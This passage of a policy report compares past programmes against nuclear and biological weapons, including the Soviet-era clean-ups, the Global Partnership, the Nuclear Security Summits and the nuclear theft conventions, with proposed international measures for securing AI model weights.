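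Vetting fits the present risk better. The Energy Department struggled with vetting because foreign ministries held the information it needed, whereas an AI company can check its own applicants' references and criminal records. It could limit the stricter checks to the few employees who can access model weights, security systems or the details of filters. Vetting would miss someone who becomes an extremist after being hired, so the company would also have to restrict and log what each person can open. Lie detectors are a doubtful addition because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening, although the CIA uses them on all its staff.

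Exit duties cost little and suit knowledge that soon goes out of date. A company can end a leaver's access on the last day, require silence about filters and security for a year or so, and ask former staff to report suspicious approaches. Soviet scientists might not have objected to such duties, since a majority of those Ball and Gerber surveyed favoured controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. A company could use the duties to silence employees who want to warn the public, so the rules would need an exception for people who report to a regulator. Scher also suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid whistleblowers over $2 billion since 2010.

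Visa restrictions are the weakest of the four. Closing the St Petersburg course made sense because few places taught the subject and the students came from one country. AI courses are available everywhere, and a member of an extremist group may be a citizen of the country restricting visas. Tight restrictions would also conflict with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which recommends making immigration easier for AI scientists. Offering visas could do more good. Many of the Biopreparat scientists ended up in the United States and Europe, and a researcher under pressure from a gang or a hostile government might also accept an offer to move, especially if it covered the family.

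## Biological threat reduction and the Global Partnership

The Soviet germ-weapons program left behind factories, stocks of live germs, and its scientists' knowledge. The United States could pay to demolish the factories, but the germs were harder to deal with because nobody could count them and fly them out, as the Sapphire team had done with Kazakhstan's uranium.

### Why a pathogen resembles a data file

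Unlike uranium, pathogens multiply. In good conditions, the anthrax bacterium divides roughly every half hour, so one cell can have over a million descendants ten hours later. The amount stolen therefore doesn't show how much the thief could eventually have.

Counting vials is not a reliable safeguard, because laboratories sometimes lose track of them. In 2014, staff clearing a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, although officially only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, still held the virus. Governments also cannot simply ban live cultures, because hospitals use them to check diagnostic tests and companies use them to make vaccines.

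The weights of an AI model share all three properties, since a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, and most people who run models do so for harmless reasons. Weights are easier to copy than a pathogen, because copying a file takes no skill and gives an exact duplicate, whereas a careless grower can kill a culture. But a company's private model can be harder to obtain, since it has no wild source, while anthrax lives in soil. Smallpox is closer to such a model because it survives only in laboratories, but it may not stay scarce. In 2018 Canadian researchers described how they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA fragments ordered from a company. For some viruses, then, a skilled laboratory can start from the genetic sequence, which is a data file.

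### Stepnogorsk and the anthrax island

The Soviet Union had the world's largest biological weapons programme, according to NTI's *Kazakhstan Biological Overview*, and could mass-produce the agents of plague, smallpox, anthrax and other diseases. It had joined the treaty that bans such weapons, but hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, which officially ran civilian institutes for vaccines and medicines.

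Biopreparat's plant at Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan, was meant to produce anthrax in wartime. Its former director, Ken Alibek, who defected in 1992, said it could make about 300 tonnes in less than a year. NTI's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center* describes how American-funded teams dismantled the plant in stages. One stage, which ended in December 2000, produced only the paperwork for the next, in which workers removed the remaining auxiliary equipment. In 2006 the Pentagon dismantled two former production buildings.

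The second big job was on Vozrozhdeniya, an Aral Sea island shared by Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan, where the Soviet army had run open-air germ tests. After a deadly leak from a Soviet anthrax plant alarmed the West, the army moved large quantities of spores to the island in the late 1980s, soaked them in bleach and buried them in 11 pits. American scientists began surveying the island in 1997 and still found live spores in samples from six of the pits, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

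By late 2001 the shrinking sea had joined the island to the mainland, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Russia Announces Plans to Participate in Research on Vozrozhdeniye Island*. Someone had also just posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists. On 22 October the United States agreed to spend up to $6 million on the site. Bleek's *U.S. to Clean Up Soviet-Era Germ Warfare Site in Uzbekistan* reports that the plan covered the 11 pits, about 20 buildings and better security at Uzbek research centres. The Pentagon's threat-reduction agency, DTRA, says the programme eliminated more than 12 tons of weaponised anthrax there.

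That was the closest the biological work came to Project Sapphire, because a large stock of one agent was in one known place. But the 12 tons is only the amount the crews treated. Technicians at Oak Ridge could check the Sapphire material by weighing the drums on arrival, while the crews could not use weight to show that none of the agent had survived.

### From demolition to disease surveillance

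The Pentagon's part of this work became the Biological Threat Reduction Program. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* sorts the early projects into four types. Dismantlement projects removed surplus buildings and equipment. Biosecurity projects moved pathogens to fewer sites and restricted access to them. Biosafety projects made laboratories safe to work in. Joint research projects, funded mostly by the science centres, paid former weapons scientists and gave American officials routine access to the buildings where they worked.

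Over time, funding shifted towards detecting outbreaks. In Kazakhstan the shift dates from 8 December 2004, when the American and Kazakh governments amended their weapons agreement to allow a disease-surveillance project. The next month, according to NTI, five of the country's anti-plague stations, which watch for infections that spread from wild animals, began to receive new laboratory equipment. The Pentagon also built a monitoring station in Astana, provided about 450 people with training, vehicles and computers, and paid for a project to map where anthrax occurs in the country.

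The buildings became much bigger. In March 2010 work began in Almaty on a laboratory that Tradeline's *Biocontainment Lab Under Construction in Kazakhstan* (2011) priced at $103 million, about 17 times the limit for the whole island clean-up. It has rooms at biosafety level 3, the second-highest grade, for germs that can cause serious disease when inhaled. Most projects were far smaller, such as a diagnostic laboratory in western Ukraine that cost $1,920,432, including furniture.

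This change made sense because nobody can lock up a bacterium that lives in the soil, but quick laboratory diagnosis lets doctors treat people sooner. A deliberate attack with a pathogen may also look like a natural outbreak at first, and the same laboratory can detect both. The change suited the host countries too, since a diagnostic laboratory is more useful to a health ministry than the demolition of a weapons plant.

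It also made success harder to measure. Demolishing a building is permanent, and an inspector can confirm it with a photograph. Surveillance projects mostly have counts of stations equipped and people trained, which are as poor a guide to protection as the entries in the 1540 matrix. The Department of Defense's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program (2014-2020)* tried to go further. Researchers from RAND, an American policy institute, did fieldwork in several countries and looked for causal links between the programme and what the host countries could now do. They relied mainly on qualitative evidence, so they could describe a contribution but not measure it. The number of days between the first case of a disease and its laboratory confirmation would be a better measure, if someone had recorded it before the donors arrived.

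### The Global Partnership's pledge

At their 2002 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the leaders of the G8 industrial countries, which then included Russia, launched the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction. Alan Heyes, who had managed British projects in the former Soviet Union, reviews its first decade in the Arms Control Association's *The Global Partnership on WMD*. More than 20 countries and the European Union pledged about $20 billion over ten years, half of it from the United States, and spent around $22 billion.

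The donors therefore did slightly better than their promise. But the United States, Canada and the European Union already had sizeable programmes before 2002, so they would have spent some of that money anyway, though it is unclear how much. Much of the money went to Russia, chiefly to destroy chemical weapons and dismantle 192 retired nuclear submarines. A 2011 evaluation led by Heyes found this focus on Russia excessive, because many of the projects there had little to do with the most pressing dangers, which were by then global.

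The Partnership has no central fund. One senior official told Heyes that, strictly speaking, there are no partnership projects. Governments and international organisations run their own projects and declare them to the group, which tries to match projects that lack money or expertise with members that can supply it. A small donor can therefore add a few million dollars to a large country's project without setting up its own agency. The G7 presidency, which changes every year, also runs the Partnership, and the Partnership's working group meets twice a year.

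In 2011 the leaders extended the Partnership indefinitely and expanded its work to the rest of the world. They set no new collective target, and one official argued that demanding fixed pledges would deter new members. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the other seven countries suspended it from the G8, and the Partnership continued without Russia, which had received most of its help. The Partnership now has 31 members, including former aid recipients such as Ukraine and Kazakhstan.

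Members gave biology higher priority from 2014, according to Chatham House's *Evaluation of the Global Partnership*, although a biosecurity subgroup already existed. Since 2021 they have paid particular attention to biological risks in Africa. Davenport (2026), in *France Announces Priorities for Global Partnership*, reports 344 projects in 158 countries during 2025. Nearly half dealt with nuclear and radiological security, more than 100 with biological threats and 56 with chemical ones.

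In 2026 Chatham House, a London policy institute, finished an evaluation of the Partnership funded by two of its members, Canada and Britain. Chatham House looked closely at only 13 projects or groups of projects out of thousands. It judged that the Partnership had played a "decisive role" in reducing the risks it was set up to address, though the Partnership itself admits that its precise impact is hard to quantify. The criticisms are more specific and probably more reliable. Some members hardly take part, each presidency tends to start afresh, a few donors supply most of the money and leadership, and outsiders see the Partnership as a Western club.

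### What the Partnership has said about AI

Canada, which held the presidency in 2025, made new technology a priority. That June it held a workshop on AI, gene editing, 3D printing and drones with Wilton Park, a British conference centre. Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* acknowledged that governments had long recognised the threats and opportunities but that "little has been done to date to develop effective programmatic responses". By January 2026 the members had launched a strategy on how they could use such tools for "deterrence, detection, and response".

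That strategy is mainly about using AI against weapons of mass destruction. The members have not taken on the separate task of keeping AI itself from terrorists. France, which took over in 2026, mentioned "emerging technologies" but not AI by name in its opening statement to the Global Partnership (2026). Its listed priorities are better governance, new members and more publicity.

The clearest statement about non-state actors came from unofficial talks between American and Chinese participants, who issued NTI's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) in February 2026. It calls for cooperation to stop non-state actors from misusing modern biology. The statement binds neither government, but unofficial channels like this matter more because China is not a member of the Partnership.

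### The allegations about laboratories in Ukraine

On 6 March 2022, ten days after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Russian spokesman claimed that Ukraine had been destroying traces of a Pentagon-funded military biological programme. China repeated the claim. Russia then requested a Security Council meeting, where other members called the claim "a lie" and "utter nonsense", according to the Inquirer's *UN* report. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said the UN was not aware of any such programme.

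A week later Russia submitted documents. Nakamitsu repeated her answer and, according to the UN Security Council record, added that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate the material. *UN still sees no sign of biological weapons in Ukraine* (UN News, 2022) reports that a senior UN disarmament official gave the same answer in October, at the third formal meeting Russia had requested on the subject. In November only China joined Russia in voting for a commission of inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

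The laboratories had never been secret. The State Department had described the programme in April 2020, as the Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia* recalls, saying it helped Ukraine to "consolidate and secure pathogens" in government buildings while allowing peaceful research. But this openness did not protect the programme. The story was plausible because the Pentagon did pay for the programme and the laboratories did handle dangerous germs, as they must to diagnose dangerous diseases. The Soviet Union had also once hidden a real weapons programme behind vaccine research.

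In 2026 the attack came from inside the donor government. On 12 June Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US director of national intelligence, announced evidence of American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026). She said that powerful people had covered it up. She did not claim that the laboratories made weapons, but said that some had done "gain-of-function" research, which alters germs in ways that can make them more infectious or harmful. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter from George Mason University, replied that the evidence consisted of four slides, none from a finished intelligence assessment and two taken from a Russian briefing. The Express Tribune (2026) noted that the material identified only four laboratories in Ukraine.

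Gabbard had a reasonable point about safety, since a laboratory that stores pathogens in a war zone is at risk, but this doesn't show that anyone hid the programme. A Russian foreign ministry official demanded answers again in January 2026, the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026) reported.

Ukraine and the United States had no good way to disprove Russia's biological weapons accusations. If Russia had accused Ukraine of diverting reactor fuel, IAEA inspectors could have investigated. No equivalent body exists in the biological field, so the best available reply was that the UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine.

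Donors to AI security would face the same problem, since no international inspectorate exists for AI either. If Western governments paid for a laboratory in a poorer country to test whether AI models help people make poisons or break into computer systems, its staff would have to ask the models for exactly that help, and an accuser could quote from their files. Funding from a defence ministry would make the accusation easier still. The donors could reduce the risk by publishing the contracts at the start, though Ukraine's experience suggests that this would not be enough on its own. They could also pay through civilian agencies, leave ownership with the host and invite observers from countries outside the group.

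### What a donor fund for AI security could buy

Each kind of project that threat-reduction donors have supported has a rough counterpart for AI. The table's last column gives an example of what would still get through.

| Donors have paid for | An AI fund could pay for | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Secure storage for pathogens | Guards, access controls and activity logs at public data centres | An employee with permission to open a file who copies it |
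| Disease surveillance | A national office that collects reports of AI incidents | Incidents that the victims keep quiet |
| Training against smuggling | Export-control and customs staff | A group that rents computing power abroad under a false name |
| Diagnostic laboratories | Laboratories that evaluate AI models | A model that somebody alters after the test |

Secure data centres are the most obvious purchase but perhaps the least valuable, because the companies that own the models most worth stealing can pay for their own security. Grants would make sense for universities and public research centres in poorer countries, where the main worry is theft or secret use of the chips. The biological programme moved pathogens into fewer, better-guarded buildings, and a fund could likewise help a country replace scattered small clusters with one shared national centre, though a bigger centre is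 also a better target. Donors should therefore pay to secure chips a country already has, and be much more reluctant to buy new ones.

Incident reporting probably offers the best value. A disease laboratory can identify anthrax without knowing whether its release was natural or deliberate, and a reporting office could likewise work without knowing who had stolen a model or where they were running it. It would collect reports of stolen chips, copied weights and attacks in which criminals had used AI, and pass them to other countries in a common format. Five similar break-ins in a month would be a warning that might be missed if each were seen alone. However, companies dislike admitting to thefts. Doctors report dangerous diseases partly because the law requires it, and the host country would have to pass a similar law before the office could do much.

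Evaluation laboratories would cost more in salaries than in equipment. If a data-centre chip costs about $30,000, the price of the diagnostic laboratory in western Ukraine would buy some 60 of them, ample to run and test a large open-weight model but not to train one. Keeping testers would be harder than buying chips, because good ones could earn far more at an AI company. A shared regional laboratory might keep its staff better than a dozen national ones. Export-control officers are cheaper to employ, and countries on smuggling routes need them most. In each case, donors should agree at the start who will pay the staff in year six, since equipment is easier to fund than wages.

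An AI fund would not have to dismantle submarines, so it would need far less than $20 billion. Even $100 million a year, less than a third of what the Pentagon's programme recently received, would pay for many small offices and training courses.

No amount of funding would prevent some of the worst cases. A person who has already downloaded an open-weight model can run it on their own equipment, even in a country with excellent laws and a well-funded incident office. Donors also can't help where a government refuses to let them in or is itself protecting the group. If thieves copy the weights of a leading model from a rich company, the fund can at most help other countries notice the consequences sooner.

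The Global Partnership could host such work without a new treaty, because it already matches donors with projects. Its remit covers nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so it could reasonably fund tests of whether a model helps someone grow a pathogen, but funding the protection of chips from ordinary criminals would stretch that remit. Its Western image would be an even bigger handicap in AI than in biology, because many of the governments that most need export-control staff also buy technology from China and would not want to appear to take sides.

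## The Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016

The Global Partnership leaves its work mostly to officials, but the Nuclear Security Summits brought presidents and prime ministers together, and the host expected each to bring a promise. In Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama called nuclear terrorism the most immediate and extreme threat to global security and set the goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Leaders and ministers from 47 countries met in Washington a year later. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

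### How a summit worked

Officials did most of the bargaining before the leaders arrived. Each government appointed a senior official, called a "sherpa", to negotiate the texts and prepare its leader. Several ministries usually share responsibility for guarding nuclear material, and a sherpa who spoke for the head of government could get them to agree. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) lists this network of officials among the main reasons for the summits' success.

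Every participant had to accept each summit's communiqué, so the communiqués committed them to little. The Hague communiqué begins by reaffirming that better security will not hamper any state's right to develop nuclear energy.

The leaders made their more definite promises outside the communiqué. Each brought national pledges, which needed no other country's consent. Groups of willing countries also offered joint pledges, called gift baskets, that went further than the communiqué. These covered subjects including smuggling, disloyal staff, transport and information security.

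At the next summit, each country reported on what it had done. In 2016, Algeria reported a decree on protecting nuclear facilities and a new national committee, and Argentina reported diluting and disposing of four kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which left it with almost none (White House, 2016). Nobody inspected the results, and a country that broke its promise faced no penalty. But a leader who made a promise in 2010 could expect to meet the same colleagues two years later, and the White House credits much of the progress to this "forcing effect".

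By its count, participants made over 260 national pledges at the first three summits and had carried out more than three-quarters of them by 2016, when they made nearly 90 more.

### A gift basket in detail

The IAEA publishes recommendations on how to protect nuclear material, but they are not binding. For the 2014 summit, the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands, which hosted the first three meetings, drafted a joint statement in which countries would promise to follow them, Schneider and Jacobson (2014) reported. In The Hague 35 countries signed it. According to NTI's *Guide for Implementation and Building Confidence*, each made four commitments:

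1. to accept the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fundamentals, which list twelve elements of a national security system, from laws and penalties to plans for responding to an attack;
2. to "meet the intent" of the agency's more detailed recommendations and of its code of conduct on radioactive sources;
3. to keep improving by assessing its own system, hosting outside reviews "periodically" and acting on what the reviewers recommend;
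4. to ensure that the people responsible for nuclear security are "demonstrably competent".

The statement also listed 14 optional actions, such as lending experts to the IAEA or strengthening computer security at nuclear sites.

The third commitment is the most unusual. The IAEA has offered IPPAS reviews since 1995, but only to states that ask, according to its *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014). A team of specialists from other countries compares the host's laws and regulations with the international recommendations and usually visits a nuclear site. If the rules require two people to open a vault together but the team sees a guard open it alone, the reviewers can advise the government to correct the practice, whereas the 1540 Committee could still enter an "X" for the rule. The government receives a confidential report and can invite the team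 back later to check its progress.

The pledge leaves governments a lot of discretion. "Periodically" sets no interval, and a state can argue that it has met the intent of a recommendation without following its wording. The statement also does not explicitly require reporting, according to the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Consolidated Reporting*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Sam Nunn co-founded after leaving the Senate, suggests that governments publish the main findings of their reviews, without sensitive details, and then regular updates on what they have fixed. Without something like this, other countries can't tell whether a signatory has kept its word.

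Countries could still join the gift basket after the summits ended. In October 2014 the Netherlands sent the statement to the IAEA, which circulated it to all its members as Information Circular 869 (INFCIRC/869). Any IAEA member can now join, whether or not it attended a summit. Jordan was the first to join outside the summits, in November 2015, according to the White House's *Update on Joint Statement on Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation (INFCIRC 869)*. China and India joined at the 2016 summit, bringing the total to 38, and the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Netherlands Concerning the Strengthening of Nuclear Security Implementation* records that Switzerland followed in February 2020. Russia and Pakistan were not among the 38.

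Harvard's Belfer Center considers it perhaps the most multilateral commitment to come out of the summits, but the review system behind it is small. The IAEA has carried out a little over a hundred IPPAS missions in three decades, or three or four a year. The Stanley Center (2019) concluded that wider use of these missions would require more certified reviewers and more active support from the companies and institutes that run nuclear sites.

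The quality of a review also depends on the text reviewers work from. The IAEA is now revising its main recommendations on physical protection, and NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) argues that they need to be specific enough for regulators, operators and reviewers to interpret them consistently.

### What the participants delivered

The American government published most of the figures, and it usually counted from the Prague speech rather than from the first summit.

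| Result | April 2009 to March 2014 | March 2014 to early 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium and plutonium removed or disposed of | Nearly 3,000 kg, from 27 countries | About 450 kg of uranium, from 10 countries |
| Countries that gave up their highly enriched uranium | 12 | 3 |
| Reactors converted to safer fuel or confirmed shut | 24, in 14 countries | At least 4 |

The earlier figures come from the White House's *Advancing Global Nuclear Security* (2014) and the later ones from Obama's *Highly Enriched Uranium Minimization Activities Since March 2014*. Engineers convert a reactor by redesigning its fuel so that the reactor no longer needs highly enriched uranium, and the old fuel can then leave the country.

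A country counts as free of highly enriched uranium if it has less than one kilogram left, a small fraction of the IAEA's 25 kg significant quantity. By 2016, 29 countries and Taiwan had removed enough of their stocks to qualify, including every South American country that once had the material. Indonesia, the last holder in South-East Asia, was due to follow by September 2016, according to the White House's *Eliminating All Highly Enriched Uranium from Indonesia* (2016).

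The removals amount to about 3.4 tonnes, or roughly 0.2% of today's world stock. The United States had diluted 24 tonnes of its own surplus weapons uranium by the time of the Hague summit. But weight is a poor measure of the removals' value, because a thief needs only one badly guarded site. The White House counts more than 50 facilities in 30 countries where the material has been removed or diluted, and estimates that this material could have made over 150 weapons.

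More than 80 countries also ratified the amended convention on physical protection between 2009 and 2016, enough to bring it into force. The Nuclear Security Summit website lists security upgrades at 32 buildings that stored weapons-usable material and radiation detectors at 328 border crossings, airports and seaports.

### How much the summits caused

Most of these activities began before the summits. The United States had been helping other countries convert research reactors since 1978, and in 2004 the Energy Department combined its conversion and removal work in a single programme. States agreed on the amendment to the convention in 2005. Only 15 or so of the 29 countries that gave up their uranium did so after the Prague speech. According to VOA, the American government's broadcaster, the 2014 tally also included a year when no summit had yet been held.

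The best evidence that the summits mattered is that officials in Ukraine and Japan clearly timed the removal of nuclear material to them. At the 2010 summit, Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium, enough for four bombs, and the last of it left in March 2012, days before the Seoul summit. In 2014, Japan promised to give up more than 500 kg of uranium and plutonium from a research facility, and ships took it away in March 2016, shortly before the last summit.

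Ukraine might have given up the uranium eventually anyway. The United States had been asking for years, and it provided replacement fuel and helped build a new research facility in Kharkiv. But even a delay of a few years would have been serious, because Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and in 2022 shelled the Kharkiv institute that had once held much of the uranium.

The total number of pledges is weaker evidence of the summits' effect. Each country chose what to promise, and an official who wants to spare the president embarrassment will suggest something the ministries already plan to do. The White House's figure of three-quarters therefore shows that governments mostly kept their promises, but not how many would have acted without a summit. It also counts a decree in one country the same as half a tonne of bomb material in another.

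The White House says the progress "would almost certainly not all have transpired" without the summits, a modest claim that is probably correct. The meetings sped up removals and ratifications for which the money, technology and legal texts already existed. They would have achieved much less if Obama had started from nothing in 2010.

### What the summits left out

The summits' largest omission was military material. According to NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report*, 83% of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material was in military programmes and outside international mechanisms. The communiqués reaffirmed that states must guard this material too, but no state had to show others that it did. In 2016 the United States and Britain described some of their measures for protecting it. Most of the effort went into civilian stocks, which foreign visitors can see without learning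 military secrets.

The limited invitations were also a problem. The Netherlands invited 53 countries to The Hague, according to the Nuclear Security Summit's *2014* page, out of 193 members of the UN. The hosts never invited Iran or North Korea. A small group can agree faster, and Washington sometimes used an invitation as a reward. In December 2010, Belarus agreed to give up its highly enriched uranium, and the United States said it looked forward to seeing Belarus at the Seoul summit. Belarus suspended the plan in August 2011 after new American sanctions and did not go to Seoul.

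Nobody could require a country to make a pledge or to keep one. When NTI published its 2014 index of nuclear security, NTI president Joan Rohlfing said there were no common international standards, no body with the mandate and resources for proper oversight, and no mechanism for holding countries to account. She said many governments saw nuclear security as a purely sovereign matter. INFCIRC/869 partly addressed these gaps by giving its signatories a common standard, though they still judged for themselves whether they had met it.

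In November 2014 Russia announced that it would not attend the 2016 summit, as The New Republic's *Russia and the U.S. Need to Get Along* reports. Russian officials objected to the hosts' influence over the agenda and said that the IAEA should lead instead. The boycott was also part of the wider breakdown in relations after Russia annexed Crimea. Earlier that year the US Energy Department had barred Russian scientists from its laboratories, and in December Congress cut all funding for nuclear security work in Russia.

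The last summit therefore lacked the country with the most fissile material, stored in the most buildings. The same article cites a study directed by Harvard's Matthew Bunn, which found that Russia's state nuclear company had dismissed hundreds of senior managers for corruption. Russian police had also arrested the director of one of the country's largest plutonium and uranium plants. Guards at the gate are unlikely to stop insiders such as corrupt managers.

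### After the last summit

The leaders left the work to existing organisations. In 2016 they issued action plans for five of them: the UN, the IAEA, Interpol, the Global Partnership, and a 2006 Russian–American initiative against nuclear terrorism. The sherpas continued to meet as a Nuclear Security Contact Group, which countries that had not attended the summits could join.

The IAEA became the main venue. It held ministerial conferences on nuclear security in 2013 and December 2016. Reporting on the second, Tabirian (2016) wrote in *IAEA's Role in Nuclear Security Takes Shape at High-Level Conference* that the agency was inheriting its members' summit commitments. The IAEA's *International Conference on Nuclear Security* records that its director general urged members to use peer reviews "as needed", which is softer than the promise in INFCIRC/869 to host them periodically. The conferences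 of 2020 and 2024 followed the same pattern, though the 2024 meeting ended without an agreed ministerial declaration. These meetings are open to all the agency's members, including Russia, but ministers attend instead of presidents, and nobody expects each minister to bring something new.

The 2006 initiative, the other forum that Russia and the United States shared, had 89 members and paused after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Romania set up a successor, which has 63 members (NTI, 2026), not including Russia, China or India.

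NTI's Nuclear Security Index has scored countries from 0 to 100 since 2012 on their laws, practices and conditions such as political stability. In 2023 the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell for the first time, by 2.5 points, according to NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security*. Eleven of these 22 countries did less to reassure others about their security than in 2020. Only Belarus and Britain did more, both by hosting peer reviews.

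In the latest edition, which NTI published on 15 September 2026, the American score fell by 10 points to 66, the largest drop for any country in the index's history, and the Russian score fell by 7 to 47, the South Korean broadcaster SBS reported. NTI attributes the American decline mainly to the White House eroding the independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear sites. This loss of independence matters, but it does not show that American warheads or plutonium have become easier to steal, because the Energy Department and the armed forces guard nearly all of them.

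NTI found that of 50 countries and areas with nuclear facilities or weapons-usable material, only 26 require employees to report suspicious behaviour, and only 12 require a yearly check of computer security. It regards yearly checks as the bare minimum now that attackers use AI, and cites an attack earlier in 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NTI also found that 12 countries are still improving their own security and helping others, so the decline is not universal.

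The trend in stocks has changed direction too. NTI reports that Russia has produced about 4,000 kg of additional weapons-usable material since 2023, more than all the removals in the table above. According to IPFM, France has said it will use old weapons material for new warheads if necessary. The United States has offered its surplus plutonium to industry, and India and Pakistan are still producing material for military use. The removals still emptied dozens of sites, and the new Russian material presumably adds to stocks that are already guarded. But Obama's 2014 description of a world moving steadily towards less bomb material is no longer accurate.

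Funding is harder to track, because each donor budgets separately and the IAEA relies heavily on voluntary contributions for this work. The signs from the United States, long the largest donor, are poor. It has suspended international cooperation, according to NTI, and its Nuclear Regulatory Commission has lost about a tenth of its staff.

### The AI summits

Governments have held four summits on AI since 2023, and Switzerland plans to host the next in Geneva in 2027.

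| Summit | Main pledges | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to study the risks of the most capable models together; some governments and companies agreed on testing before release | No international body; Britain's new AI safety institute tested models that companies chose to share |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit | Outside researchers, unofficially |
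| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries supported a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; the United States and Britain did not sign | Nobody |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration, mostly about spreading the benefits of AI; companies promised data on how people use their models and tests in more languages | Nobody |

The AI summit in Seoul came closest to the subject of the nuclear summits. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said that a model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help non-state actors acquire chemical or biological weapons. AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to invest in computer security and safeguards against insiders to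 protect the weights of their unreleased models.

In some ways these company commitments work like a gift basket. A willing group went further than all the governments could agree to, and it set a deadline. The deadline mattered, as the Seoul nuclear summit had for Ukraine, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks within about a week of the Paris meeting. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies by March 2025. The other eight of the twenty signatories had missed the deadline and faced no consequences.

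The Seoul AI commitments are weaker than INFCIRC/869 in three respects. First, the IAEA had already written the standard that the 35 countries promised to meet, while each AI company writes its own, so two companies can both keep the promise with very different levels of protection. Second, countries that joined INFCIRC/869 agreed to let outsiders review their security, while AI companies agreed to explain how outsiders are involved in their process, "if at all". Third, governments signed the nuclear pledge and could change their laws to meet it, while a company can withdraw its promise whenever its directors decide it costs too much.

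The Seoul pledge was more precise in one way, because it set a deadline. Anyone could check in February 2025 whether a company had published a framework, but there is no date by which a promise to host reviews "periodically" is clearly broken.

The AI summits also lack the reporting that gave the nuclear series continuity. In The Hague, governments reported what they had done since 2012, and the agenda stayed the same from one host to the next. AI summit hosts have changed the subject each time, and even the title, from "safety" in Britain to "action" in France and "impact" in India. The officials who prepare these summits do not have to start by reviewing earlier promises. The exception is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park and which has carried over from one summit to the next, but it reviews the evidence on risks rather than whether governments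 and companies have kept their promises.

The AI summits have some advantages over the nuclear ones. China has signed declarations at three of the four meetings, more countries attend, and the firms that own the technology make pledges themselves. But the wide attendance has probably made the texts vaguer, since some 80 governments with very different interests have to accept them. The nuclear hosts kept the communiqué bland and encouraged smaller groups to promise more alongside it. The hosts in Geneva could do the same.

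A useful basket would come from the governments of countries with leading AI developers or large data centres. They could promise to apply one agreed security standard to model weights, invite foreign specialists to review their regulators' work every three years, and publish a summary of the findings. The host could decide which sites the team sees, as it does with IPPAS, to protect trade secrets. The governments could then lodge the text with a permanent organisation that lets others join later, as the Dutch did in Vienna. But they would first have to agree on a standard and find such an organisation, since AI has no counterpart to the IAEA. UN talks on AI and the recent talks between the United States and China have produced neither.

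A leader could also announce a national pledge, such as a law on reporting stolen chips or weights. But no leader could match Ukraine's last shipment of highly enriched uranium, because a developer that deletes a model cannot prove that no copy remains.

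## Conventions that make nuclear theft a crime, and theft of AI weights

Summit pledges were not legally binding, but two conventions on nuclear crime bind every country that joins them. Their main purpose is to deny thieves and terrorists a refuge, so a member that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite the person or refer the case to its own prosecutors.

The physical protection rules in the 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material at first covered only material in international transport. According to the IAEA, the 2005 amendment extended them to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use and storage, and criminalized further acts of trafficking and sabotage.

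The Nuclear Terrorism Convention began as a Russian draft, which a United Nations working group was discussing by 1998. The talks were slow largely because governments disagreed about whether the treaty should cover the actions of states' armed forces. The final text excludes the official activities of armed forces and takes no position on whether a state may lawfully use nuclear weapons.

### The offences and the intent they require

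The amended text, the *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2005), requires each member to punish anyone who intentionally:

- steals, embezzles or fraudulently obtains nuclear material;
- moves it into or out of a country without lawful authority;
- receives, possesses, uses or transfers it without lawful authority, if this causes or is likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage;
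- attacks a nuclear facility, meaning to cause such harm through radiation or knowing that it is likely;
- demands nuclear material by force or threats, or threatens to hurt people with it.

Members must also punish attempts, accomplices, organisers and people who knowingly help a group to commit these crimes.

For theft and smuggling, a prosecutor has to show only that the suspect meant to take or move the material, so someone who steals it just for money commits the same crime as a terrorist who steals it.

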